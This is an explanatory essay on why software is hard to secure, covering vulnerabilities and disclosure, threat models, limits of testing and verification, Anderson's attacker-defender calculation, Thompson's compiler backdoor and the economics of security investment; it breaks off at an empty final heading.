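# Why Most Software Is Hard to Secure, and Why Few Organisations Can Build Systems That Resist the Best Attackers

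## What secure software means, and secure against whom

Computer security is the branch of engineering that tries to keep computer systems working as their owners intend while other people try to make them do something else. Those people may want to read a secret, change a record, lock the owner out or use the machine to attack someone else. Many attacks exploit mistakes in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids.

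Many security engineers think that almost all software in use contains vulnerabilities a capable attacker could exploit, and that only a few organisations have built systems meant to withstand the most capable attackers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "secure" means, and people use the word in several ways.

### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose a company sells a program that lets an office share documents over a network. When a user logs in, their computer sends a number giving the length of their name, then the name itself. The programmer has set aside 64 bytes of memory for the name (a byte holds roughly one letter) and has written code that copies as many bytes as the number indicates, but forgot the line that should refuse any number above 64. Nobody in the office has a name that long, so the tests pass and the company ships the program.

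Now someone sends a name of 72 bytes. The first 64 fill the space and the last eight spill into the memory that comes next. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. In this program, those next eight bytes hold the address of the instruction the processor should go to once the copying ends. The sender can therefore choose that address, and so control what the program does next. The attacker needs no password, because this happens before the program asks for one.

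An exploit is a working method or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities, and writing one usually takes more work than this. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory when a program starts, so the attacker does not know which address to write. Attackers often get around this by finding a second flaw that leaks an address and using it together with the first.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as the company does not know about the missing line. An outside researcher who finds it can keep it, sell it, use it or report it. If she reports it, convention largely determines what follows. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the usual elements: the finder tries to notify the supplier, keeps quiet for an agreed period while the supplier works on a fix, and coordinates the date on which the flaw becomes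 public. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities but does not itself require any particular disclosure policy.

The flaw then gets a CVE identifier. An organisation with authority to assign these, often the software's own maker, reserves one and publishes an entry, which is also called a CVE. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards agency NIST, the entry gives the type of flaw, the maker and the affected code; the assigning body can reject a report, and the maker can dispute it. NIST adds severity scores and other analysis in its own National Vulnerability Database, but only for flaws that are on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, in software that federal agencies use, or in software that the government classes as critical.

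A CVE entry exists only where somebody found a flaw, reported it and got the report accepted. The count also depends on the CVE Program's rules. If a buffer overflow can occur only after a particular arithmetic error, the program tells its members to treat the two as one vulnerability. The number of CVE entries for a piece of software may therefore be very different from the number of flaws in its code.

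The company now adds the missing line and publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. One office installs it that evening and is protected. Another runs the program on a machine in a cupboard that nobody has looked at for years, so the patch is never installed there. That office is worse off than before, because a description of the flaw is now public. NIST never deletes a repaired vulnerability from its database because, according to its *CVE FAQs*, the flaw "still exists in unpatched code".

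### Terms for attack and defence

The login message, the upload function and the web page that the administrator uses are all part of the program's attack surface, which means all the places where an outsider's input can reach a system. Switching off a feature that nobody needs shrinks the attack surface without requiring any new code.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the document server, it includes the processor and the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full control of the machine. The paper *seL4* (2010), which reports a machine-checked proof about a small kernel of that name, explains that the hardware offers no protection against a fault inside a kernel, so any bug there can do arbitrary damage. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, since it means only that the owner depends on the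 component, which may not deserve that trust.

The missing length check is a failure of memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Languages such as C leave the check to the programmer. Memory-safe languages enforce it, so the 72-byte name would have caused an error message or, at worst, a crash, instead of giving the attacker control. They do not prevent a programmer from forgetting to require a password.

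Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer that varied the length number would probably hit this flaw quickly. What fuzzing cannot do, and ordinary testing cannot do either, is show that no flaw remains. *seL4* has a neat illustration in one line of C:

`if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`

Two tests of the program, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, execute every line and take both branches, which many engineers would call full coverage. Both tests pass, but the program still has a division-by-zero bug on each branch. One occurs when x = 0 and y = −1, and the other when x = −1 and y = 0. A person would spot these cases in a one-line program, but nobody can be sure of having thought of every such case in a large one.

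Formal verification covers every possible input. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. For the document server, one clause of the specification might be that the program refuses any name longer than 64 bytes, and another that nobody can read a document unless its owner has shared it with them. The second clause is much harder to state precisely, because it has to settle whether deleted documents and backups count. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that requirements in ordinary language often lack precision, so software can meet them and still misbehave. Formal specifications would help, but few developers use them, partly because they find them difficult to write. The specification can also be wrong. If the owner forgot to forbid something,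 the proof will hold even though the program lets an attacker do it.

High-assurance engineering is the wider name for building software so that strong evidence, often proof, supports its security claims.

### Secure against whom

Whether the patched document server is secure depends on what is on it, who wants it and how much they can spend. The missing length check hardly mattered if the server holds canteen menus, but if it holds the designs for a submarine, the patch does little to show that the server is secure.

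Engineers call the answer to those questions a threat model. Bruce Schneier, on his blog *Schneier on Security*, describes threat modelling as working out which measures make sense in a particular situation, given the risks, the possible defences and the costs of both. Ross Anderson, in *Who Is the Opponent?*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, tells engineers to identify the likely opponents first. They can design some components, such as encryption, to resist every reasonable adversary, but a complex system that could withstand every conceivable attacker would cost too much or do too little to be worth having.

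Most criminals are after money, which limits the attacks worth making. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that the traditional rule of defending against every possible attack suits high-assurance settings but is quite wrong for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users. Those criminals have finite gains and real costs, and must profit on average. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that need fresh effort for each one. The second kind is profitable only if the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost per person targeted.

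That condition rules out many attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names, which people use to protect their accounts. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million of them costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose learning each name takes a dollar's worth of effort, and one name in ten thousand opens an account with $2,000 in it. Each dollar then brings in 20 cents on average, so the attacker loses money even though the attack sometimes works.

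A campaign from early 2026 shows how such an attacker behaves. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking attacker, probably after money, took over more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon's investigators saw no use of any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried common passwords, using commercial AI services to write the tools and plans. The investigators also found the attacker's working notes on an unprotected server, which record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. This was a person or small group of modest skill, so the case is little evidence of what the best criminals can do. But it does show that ordinary precautions can protect against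 an attacker who has no reason to prefer one victim over another.

A state intelligence service often has such a reason. In 2010–11 the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ broke into Belgacom, Belgium's main telephone company. As Anderson recounts it, GCHQ searched its intercepted data to find three key technical staff, then took over their computers when they visited sites such as LinkedIn. It used their access to install malicious software on the company's core routers and on dozens of servers, including the billing servers, which let it cover its tracks. GCHQ wanted the mobile traffic of foreign visitors, which Belgacom carried for many other operators, and access to the European Commission's phone system.

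For a firm facing the firewall attacker, being harder to break into than other firms is often enough. That would not have helped Belgacom, because other firms did not carry the traffic GCHQ wanted. GCHQ also did not have to justify its effort by the average return across many targets, so months of work on three people made sense if Belgacom alone was worth it.

Mickens (2014), in the humorous column *This World of Ours*, divides all adversaries into "Mossad" and "not-Mossad", and claims that a good password and some common sense will stop the second but nothing will stop the first. A slide from a University of Edinburgh lecture on threat actors similarly reads "Not much works against the intelligence community". Both slogans oversimplify, since skilled gangs and smaller states fall somewhere in between, and Anderson warns that spies' tools often reach criminals eventually. RAND, a US research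 institute, has a finer scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker it should stop. The highest, SL5, should stop top-tier attackers, the few state services able to spend years and very large sums on a single target.

### Three claims that share a word

Suppose the maker of the document server now advertises it as secure. This might mean that the code has no known flaws, so every CVE entry against it has a patch. A buyer should want at least that much, but it covers only the flaws people have found so far. The server met the same standard the day before the researcher looked at it, even though the length check was already missing.

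The maker might instead mean that the code has no flaws of a given class. Rewriting it in a memory-safe language would support that claim for buffer overflows, except in some code that bypasses the language's rules, and the claim would still hold against a more skilled researcher. The proof in *seL4* covers a much wider class of flaws. It shows that the kernel's C code never departs from its specification, provided that the compiler, the hardware and a few other parts work correctly. Even so, the paper warns that the proof does not make the kernel "secure for all purposes", because security depends on the whole system, including its people.

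Buyers usually want to know whether an organisation that runs the software will resist intrusion, which depends only partly on good code. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Where investigators knew how an outside attacker got in, 31% of cases began with an exploited vulnerability, 16% with phishing (a message that tricks someone into letting the attacker in) and 13% with the abuse of passwords or other credentials. Human action or error played some part in 62% of all breaches, and a supplier or other third party in 48%. Flawless software would therefore have closed only the most common route. The figures include only breaches that somebody noticed, and the motive in finance, healthcare and manufacturing was overwhelmingly money, so they describe ordinary crime better than attacks by states.

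Conversely, an organisation can run flawed software and still be hard to break into if it keeps the software off the internet, monitors it closely and limits what any one machine can reach.

The common view about software therefore contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is about code, and holds that almost all software is exploitable. The relevant evidence includes theory about how hard it is to find or exclude every flaw, the economics of why makers leave flaws in, counts of flaws in deployed programs, large automated searches for flaws, and records of how quickly owners install patches. The second is about intrusion, and holds that few organisations can hold off a top-tier attacker. Here the relevant evidence is what high-assurance systems have cost to build, what happened when skilled people attacked them, which well-defended organisations were breached anyway, what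 buyers pay for exploits, and how experts grade defences. Experiments in which AI systems attack software, write it or prove it correct bear on both claims and on how long either will stay true.

There is less evidence about intrusion, because a top-tier intelligence service that gets in tries to leave no trace, and one that fails has no reason to announce it. Much of what outsiders know about the Belgacom operation comes from documents that Edward Snowden took while working as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency.

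## Why finding every flaw is harder than finding one

No tool can read any program and always report correctly whether an outsider could make it reveal a secret, so the maker of the document server cannot rely on one. Suppose such a tool existed. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P, sealed off from everything else, and prints the secret once P finishes. The second program leaks the secret if and only if P eventually stops, so the tool's verdict on it would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program.

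Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can sort every program correctly into the two groups.

Strictly, this applies only to programs that can use unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so a tool could in principle check every state the machine can be in. This is little help in practice, because even the 64 bytes that the server sets aside for a user's name can hold about 10<sup>154</sup> different contents. Donaldson (2026), looking back on a career spent partly on formal verification, notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components.

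Secure software is possible despite Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but someone can still prove that a particular program is safe. It also allows tools that sometimes give no answer, or that reject some harmless programs along with the dangerous ones. The compiler for a memory-safe language does the latter, and programmers accept this and rewrite the rejected code.

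The builders of *seL4* made their kernel easier to prove correct. They kept interrupts off for most of the time it runs, so that almost nothing can happen halfway through an operation, and they verified only a single-processor version. Most existing software has not been simplified in this way, and its owners cannot expect a checker to give a definite answer. Automatic tools can be fragile even on code written with proof in mind. Donaldson recounts that Amazon Web Services has seen previously verified code fail verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits.

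### What testing leaves out

Without a proof, the maker can try to test every possible input. The one-line division program from the previous section takes two whole numbers. If each occupies 32 bits, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs, or about 18 quintillion, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. A function that takes one such number has 4.3 billion possible inputs, and the same machine could test them all in about four seconds. Exhaustive testing therefore works for very small pieces of code but soon becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows.

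The division program has another, much rarer fault besides the two divisions by zero that *seL4* points out. If x is −2,147,483,648, the lowest number that fits in 32 bits, and y is −1, the answer should be 2,147,483,648, which is one too large to fit. On an ordinary PC the program will usually crash. The only other pair that triggers this fault is the same two values swapped. Random testing at a billion pairs a second would take about three centuries, on average, to hit either pair. A programmer who knows this quirk could write both down in a minute.

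An engineer who cares only about accidents can ignore a fault like that, because hardly any user will trigger it by accident, but an attacker who benefits from the crash will send that pair every time. Brady, Anderson and Ball point out in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999) that a tester's results are almost no further help in predicting how a program will perform for an ordinary customer whose inputs are quite different. An attacker's inputs differ from the tester's even more than such a customer's do.

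### Anderson's calculation

The attacker still has to find a flaw, and the defender can look for it too. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson worked out who should win. He imagines Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers, and Brian, who must stop him. The army's computer runs a large software product with a million bugs, and each bug takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him ten million hours.

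A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours together produce one failure every 1,000 hours. Paddy can therefore expect to find about one bug in the year, and Brian about 10,000. Brian's bugs are only 1% of the total, so the chance that they include Paddy's is also about 1%.

Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Those figures do not follow from the paper's inputs, because they would require 100 million hours of testing a year. Correcting the error strengthens the argument, since it lowers the defender's chances. Anderson also has Brian finding Paddy's bug after ten years, but on the stated inputs he would still have only about a 10% chance.

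If a bug takes a billion hours of testing on average to appear, the chance of having found it after t hours is 1 − e<sup>−t/1,000,000,000</sup>. Brian would therefore need about 2.3 billion hours of testing for a 90% chance of finding it, which is 230 years of his effort and 2.3 million times the hours Paddy spent.

The gap is so large because Paddy, the attacker, can use any of the million bugs, while Brian, the defender, needs to find the particular one Paddy found. If N bugs are equally well hidden, a defender needs about 2.3 × N times as many hours to have a 90% chance of finding the attacker's bug as the attacker needs, on average, to find it.

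The formula also helps in judging the remedies Anderson considers. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, but the ratio is still 23,000 to one. If half the dangerous bugs are buffer overflows and a new compiler removes them all, the ratio halves. Making the security-critical part of the system very small reduces it far more. With ten bugs in that part, the ratio is 23 to one, and Brian, who has 10,000 times Paddy's hours, should win easily. Anderson did not expect to see this soon, mainly because a small trusted core would make work harder for the application developers platform makers want to attract.

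Machines now do much of the testing. The table shows the positions of attacker and defender after a year if both get the same speed-up and Anderson's other inputs stay the same.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds | Chance that Brian has found any given one | Paddy's bugs that Brian lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | about 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | about 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | about 37 |
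| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | about 0.05 |

Faster testing at first makes things much worse for the defender, then almost ends the problem. The turning point comes when Brian has done a billion hours of testing, which is how long a typical bug takes to appear. Even with a thousandfold speed-up, he would spend roughly the first five weeks in the bad period, unless he did the testing before anyone installed the product. He would also have to fix about a million bugs and get every fix installed.

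### How testing improves software

The good result in the last row depends on the unrealistic assumption that every bug is equally hard to find. In practice, testers find the obvious bugs within minutes, while others might take centuries to find.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), worked out what happens when the rates differ. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour. It survives t hours of testing with probability e<sup>−λt</sup>, so its expected contribution to later failures is λe<sup>−λt</sup>. Very frequent faults contribute little, because testers will already have removed them. Very rare ones contribute little because they hardly ever occur. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et), with e about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore fails at a rate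 of at most

N / (e × t).

With 1,000 faults and a million hours of testing, the program should run for at least 2,718 hours between failures on average.

The proof assumes that removing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others, that the mix of inputs stays the same, and that someone corrects every fault as soon as it causes a failure. In an experiment on three versions of a program, which had 31 distinct faults between them, most of the observed times to failure were better than the bound, as they should be.

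This is only an upper limit. Brady and colleagues argue that large systems tend to follow the same pattern in practice, with a failure rate of about k/t over a wide range of testing times t, where k is a constant that depends on the quality of the code and the scope of the tests. They were trying to explain measurements of IBM's mainframe software from the 1980s that showed reliability growing about this slowly. Under this rule, software that must run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing, and halving the failure rate means doubling the total testing time. The rule holds when bugs are spread evenly over the scale of difficulty, so that each tenfold increase in testing uncovers about as many new bugs as the last.

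This changes the result for Paddy and Brian. After Brian has tested for d hours and fixed what he found, the failure rate is k/d. If Paddy then tests for a hours, he finds about k × a/d bugs that Brian missed, so only the ratio of their efforts matters. If a million bugs are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude in difficulty, k is about 43,000. Paddy, with one ten-thousandth of Brian's hours, then finds about four bugs that Brian missed. He would still find about four if both of them worked a thousand times faster.

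Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under the standard assumptions, anything that makes bugs easier or harder to find, such as publishing the source code, helps attackers and defenders equally. So whether cheap testing eventually solves the defender's problem depends on how the difficulty of finding bugs is distributed. The mainframe data suggest that this difficulty varies widely, though Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, consider a different distribution that gives a less pessimistic bound on reliability. A finite supply of bugs must eventually run out, but finding them all may take more testing than anyone can afford.

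The equal treatment of both sides is also an idealisation, and Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists many ways it can fail. Late fixes put defenders at a disadvantage, and according to the mainframe study IBM fixed a bug the eighth time someone reported it. Bugs may also resemble each other. Banks had used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for some 20 years with little attention from outsiders. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Defenders can also exploit similarity by removing a whole class of flaws at once.

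### Whether flaws can run out

Much the same question arose in a 2014 policy dispute over whether the US government should hoard the vulnerabilities it finds or get them fixed. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, argued that the answer depends on whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each repair removes a good part of what attackers could use. But if they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different flaws, as with Paddy and Brian, and repairing the ones the Americans find will do little to hinder the Chinese.

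Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but not equally hard to find, and still favoured fixing nearly all of them. One reason was Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. That would be very unlikely in Anderson's original model, but it is much less surprising if people with similar tools look in similar places. A few such cases, or even a high measured rate of rediscovery, would therefore not show that the total number of flaws is small.

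In a keynote that August, a copy of which appeared on Kill Screen, the security analyst Dan Geer sided with those who believed vulnerabilities were sparse. He proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market and then make them all public. The high prices would get more people looking for flaws, and publication would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. Geer believed flaws were sparse enough for this to work, but accepted that if they were dense, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software makers. He also suspected that machine-written code might change the analysis, but could not tell in which direction.

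The case for ordinary patching also depends on how common flaws are. Anderson reports what he calls a disturbing argument by the researcher Eric Rescorla. If flaws are numerous and independent, disclosing and fixing one may do net harm, because the fix makes patched software barely harder to attack while the disclosure makes unpatched software trivial to attack.

Software flaws seem to be exhaustible in principle, but new code may keep them from ever running out. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) holds that researchers can make real progress on a particular product, such as the Chrome browser, but that the world contains an enormous amount of code and it changes fast. New code has had little time to be tested. Anderson suggests that a product may settle into a rough balance in which each release adds about as much unreliability as repairs since the previous release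 removed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, that any modern deployed software always has more vulnerabilities to find.

An organisation with a determined enemy may not be safe even if each product it uses has few flaws. Suppose it exposes 50 products to outsiders and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 92% chance of finding at least one.

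### Sound parts, unsound whole

The document server can be insecure even if every part of it meets its specification. In a file name, two dots mean "go up to the parent folder", so one part of the server rejects any name containing them to keep users inside the shared folder. Another part decodes names that arrive from web pages, where %2e stands for a dot. If the check runs before the decoding, an attacker can send %2e%2e. The check accepts this name, the decoder turns it into two dots, and the attacker gets out of the folder. Decoding the name before checking it would prevent this attack.

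Sometimes a dangerous combination is harder to spot. Encryption hides a message's contents but often not its length. Compression shortens a message by replacing repeated text. Suppose a program compresses its messages and then encrypts them, and an attacker can insert text into a message that also contains a secret. When the inserted text matches part of the secret, the message is slightly shorter. By watching the lengths, the attacker can guess the secret piece by piece without breaking the encryption.

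A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs that might interact like this, as well as larger groups. Proofs can cover combinations, but each component's proof relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and someone has to show that the other components satisfy them. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project, who found that the interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable". *seL4* also warns that its model of the kernel may be too coarse to rule out covert channels, which pass information through side effects such as timing.

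### Thompson's compiler

The arguments so far assume that the program on the machine is the one the programmers wrote. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, challenged that assumption in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. A computer cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into machine instructions. Thompson explained how a compiler could insert a hidden back door during that translation.

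The attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a back door while translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this change. But people usually build a new version of a compiler by running its source through the old one, so the attacker adds a second change that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the new version. The attacker builds the altered compiler once, then deletes both changes from its source. From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but each new compiler inherits both changes and each new login program has the back door.

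Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the moral that no amount of checking source code protects people from using code they cannot trust. This also applies to proofs about source code, including the one for seL4, which holds only if the compiler works correctly.

Thompson's attack is not easy, since someone must first tamper with the compiler. David A. Wheeler also developed a good test for it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler really came from that source and the build process is repeatable, the output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden trick would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained the same one. But Thompson used the compiler only as an example. The same attack could use the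 program that loads other programs into memory, or the microcode inside the processor, and it would be harder to detect at lower levels.

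## Why the market rarely pays for secure software

Brian, the defender in Anderson's calculation, had ten million hours of testing a year and did not have to recover their cost. A company that sells software has to recover its costs, so it will pay for a proof or a long search for flaws only if customers will pay more for the result or if insecurity would cost the company itself enough. Economists have several explanations for why often neither condition holds.

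### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

One explanation comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, which Anderson applied to security. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones (lemons) worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons are for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

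Suppose two companies sell document servers. One spends an extra $500 per customer on security, which saves each customer $2,000 in expected losses from break-ins. Both advertise their servers as secure, and customers can't tell the difference, so they buy the cheaper one. The careful company can match its rival's price and earn $500 less on every sale, or it can lose the sale. It will probably stop spending the extra money, which leaves each customer $1,500 worse off than if she had paid $500 more for the secure server. The real difference in cost can be much larger. According to microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 project, the project's verified kernel cost two to three times as much as a comparable unverified kernel.

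Akerlof's argument assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for security, arguing that sellers are as ignorant as buyers. The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey is better evidence about companies that use security products than about those that make them, but the limits of testing suggest that makers can't know how many flaws remain either. If so, the careful company in the example still has much the same problem, since it knows how much it spent but can't prove to customers that the money bought anything. The remedy changes, though, because forcing sellers to reveal what they know won't help much if they know very little.

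Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but the result depends on who pays. Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products that it was going to use itself. Under the later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, sellers paid a commercial laboratory, so they had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory, though disputed cases are likely to be worse than average.

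### Losses that fall on other people

Some buyers would not pay for security even if they could recognise it. In 2000, attackers took over many poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that a computer's owner might spend $100 to protect himself but would hardly spend $1 to stop his machine attacking Amazon. Economists call this kind of cost to others an externality. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal by Camp and Wolfram to treat insecure computers like air pollution, with tradable credits for vulnerabilities.

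Cash machines provide some evidence that it matters who bears the loss. In the United States, the bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson found that banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Other differences between the four countries' banks could explain this, but the comparison suggests that liability affects both how much a company spends on security and how well it spends it.

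Software makers also have reason to hurry because their markets tend to end up with one or two dominant firms. This happens because a program often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, extra copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of winning a market worth $1 billion if it releases its program now, and a 40% chance if it spends six months removing flaws first. The delay costs it $200 million on average, so it should wait only if the flaws would cost the company, rather than its customers, more than that. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in many such markets.

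### When several people share a defence

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyses systems whose safety depends on several parties, using the analogy of a city wall. The wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort. But if attackers can climb over the lowest part, the defence is only as good as its weakest link.

Suppose companies A and B rely on the same system, and its failure would cost A $10 million and B $5 million. The system will certainly fail if neither company protects it, and each $1 million of effort cuts the chance of failure to about 37% of what it was. In the weakest-link case, only the smaller of the two companies' efforts counts.

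| How efforts combine | Each company decides alone | Both decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A spends $2.3 million, B nothing; 10% chance of failure | $2.7 million in total; 6.7% chance of failure |
| Weakest link | Each spends $1.6 million; 20% chance of failure | Each spends $2.0 million; 13% chance of failure |

In the first row, A spends until another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. B would have stopped sooner, so it spends nothing and relies on A. Together they spend too little because neither counts the other's losses. In the second row, B decides the outcome because A gains nothing by spending more than B. The outcome can be even worse than the table shows, because if each expects the other to do very little, neither has a reason to do more.

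The number of companies also matters. If 1,000 companies that would each lose $5 million depend on the same free software library, and only total effort counts, they will still spend just $1.6 million between them. The best amount for the group is $8.5 million, which would cut the chance of failure from 20% to 0.02%. In the weakest-link case, adding companies with different costs tends to make the system less reliable, because it raises the chance that one of them finds security very expensive. Searching shared code for flaws looks more like the total-effort case, while protecting a network that an intruder can enter through its worst-kept machine looks more like the weakest-link case.

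Varian also adds an attacker, and assumes that the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender has the better ratio, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it out. If the attacker has the better ratio, the defender must make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. A phone company protecting its profits against an intelligence service, as Belgacom was, may well have the worse ratio.

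### How much a company should spend

The best-known answer is from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their model covers one company, one set of information and one period. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one, and v the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z reduces the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the company's net benefit is

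[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

A firm should keep spending on security until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before, and that no amount of spending can make the information perfectly safe.

If L is $400,000, v is 50% and S = v/(1 + z/100,000), the first $100,000 of security spending would halve the chance of a successful attack. The expected loss with no spending is $200,000, but the best amount to spend is only about $41,400, or 21% of that loss. An attack would then still succeed 35% of the time. The company could reduce that chance further, but the extra spending would cost more than it saved in expected losses.

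Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of functions S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. One family is S = v/(αz + 1)<sup>β</sup>, where α and β measure how effective the spending is. The best amount in that family is at most (β/(β + 1))<sup>β+1</sup> of the expected loss, which is 25% when β is 1 and rises towards 37% as β grows. The other family is S = v<sup>αz+1</sup>, under which very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company may do best to spend nothing on it.

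The 37% rule does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that meet all the original conditions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of S, the share could approach 100%. For example, if $190,000 would remove a $200,000 expected loss entirely, and each dollar up to that point helps equally, the company should spend all $190,000. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and a co-author accept that the rule can fail, but note that two mathematicians have extended it to many other functions.

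The model also assumes that the strength of the defence doesn't change the probability of an attack, and this assumption matters more when attackers are determined. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker also weighs costs and gains, and the defender's best spending can be as high as the entire potential loss. Gordon and Loeb themselves exclude catastrophic losses and national assets, so their 37% figure doesn't apply to a budget for protecting submarine designs.

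### The case for leaving software insecure

Much insecurity may still be a sensible choice. Suppose a million offices use the document server and ten of them hold something a top-tier attacker wants. If resisting that attacker adds $1,000 to the cost of every copy, the total is $1 billion, or $100 million for each office that needs the protection. The other offices are better off with ordinary precautions, backups and perhaps insurance. A special version for the ten would probably be cheaper, but they would have to share its whole development cost, which may be one reason so few such products exist.

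I find this convincing for canteen menus, but less so where the same program runs in a canteen and a ministry, as popular software often does, or where a break-in mostly harms people who had no say in the purchase. Gordon and colleagues have extended the 37% model to losses borne by such outsiders. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports their finding that the best spending for society exceeds the company's own best amount by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. That extra spending could still be large if the outsiders' losses are much greater than the company's.

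### How good the evidence is

Any of this is hard to test because the data on what insecurity costs are poor. In a 2001 survey cited by Gordon and Loeb, losses averaged over $2 million per organisation, but only among those that gave an estimate. Sasha Romanosky's 2016 study of about 12,000 incidents found that the typical cost was below $200,000, about 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. If that is right, many companies have little reason to spend more on security, but such records mostly leave out harm to customers and breaches that nobody noticed.

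Share prices give a more independent measure. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found in 2004 that companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. Telang and Wattal found in 2007 that a software maker lost about 0.6% when someone announced a flaw in its product. The smaller fall for makers fits the theory that others bear most of the loss, but the two studies covered different companies and events. Neither shows whether the falls lasted or were large enough to change how anyone writes software. A direct test would compare the profits of careful and careless makers, and investors have as much trouble as customers telling the two apart.

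### Attempts to change the incentives

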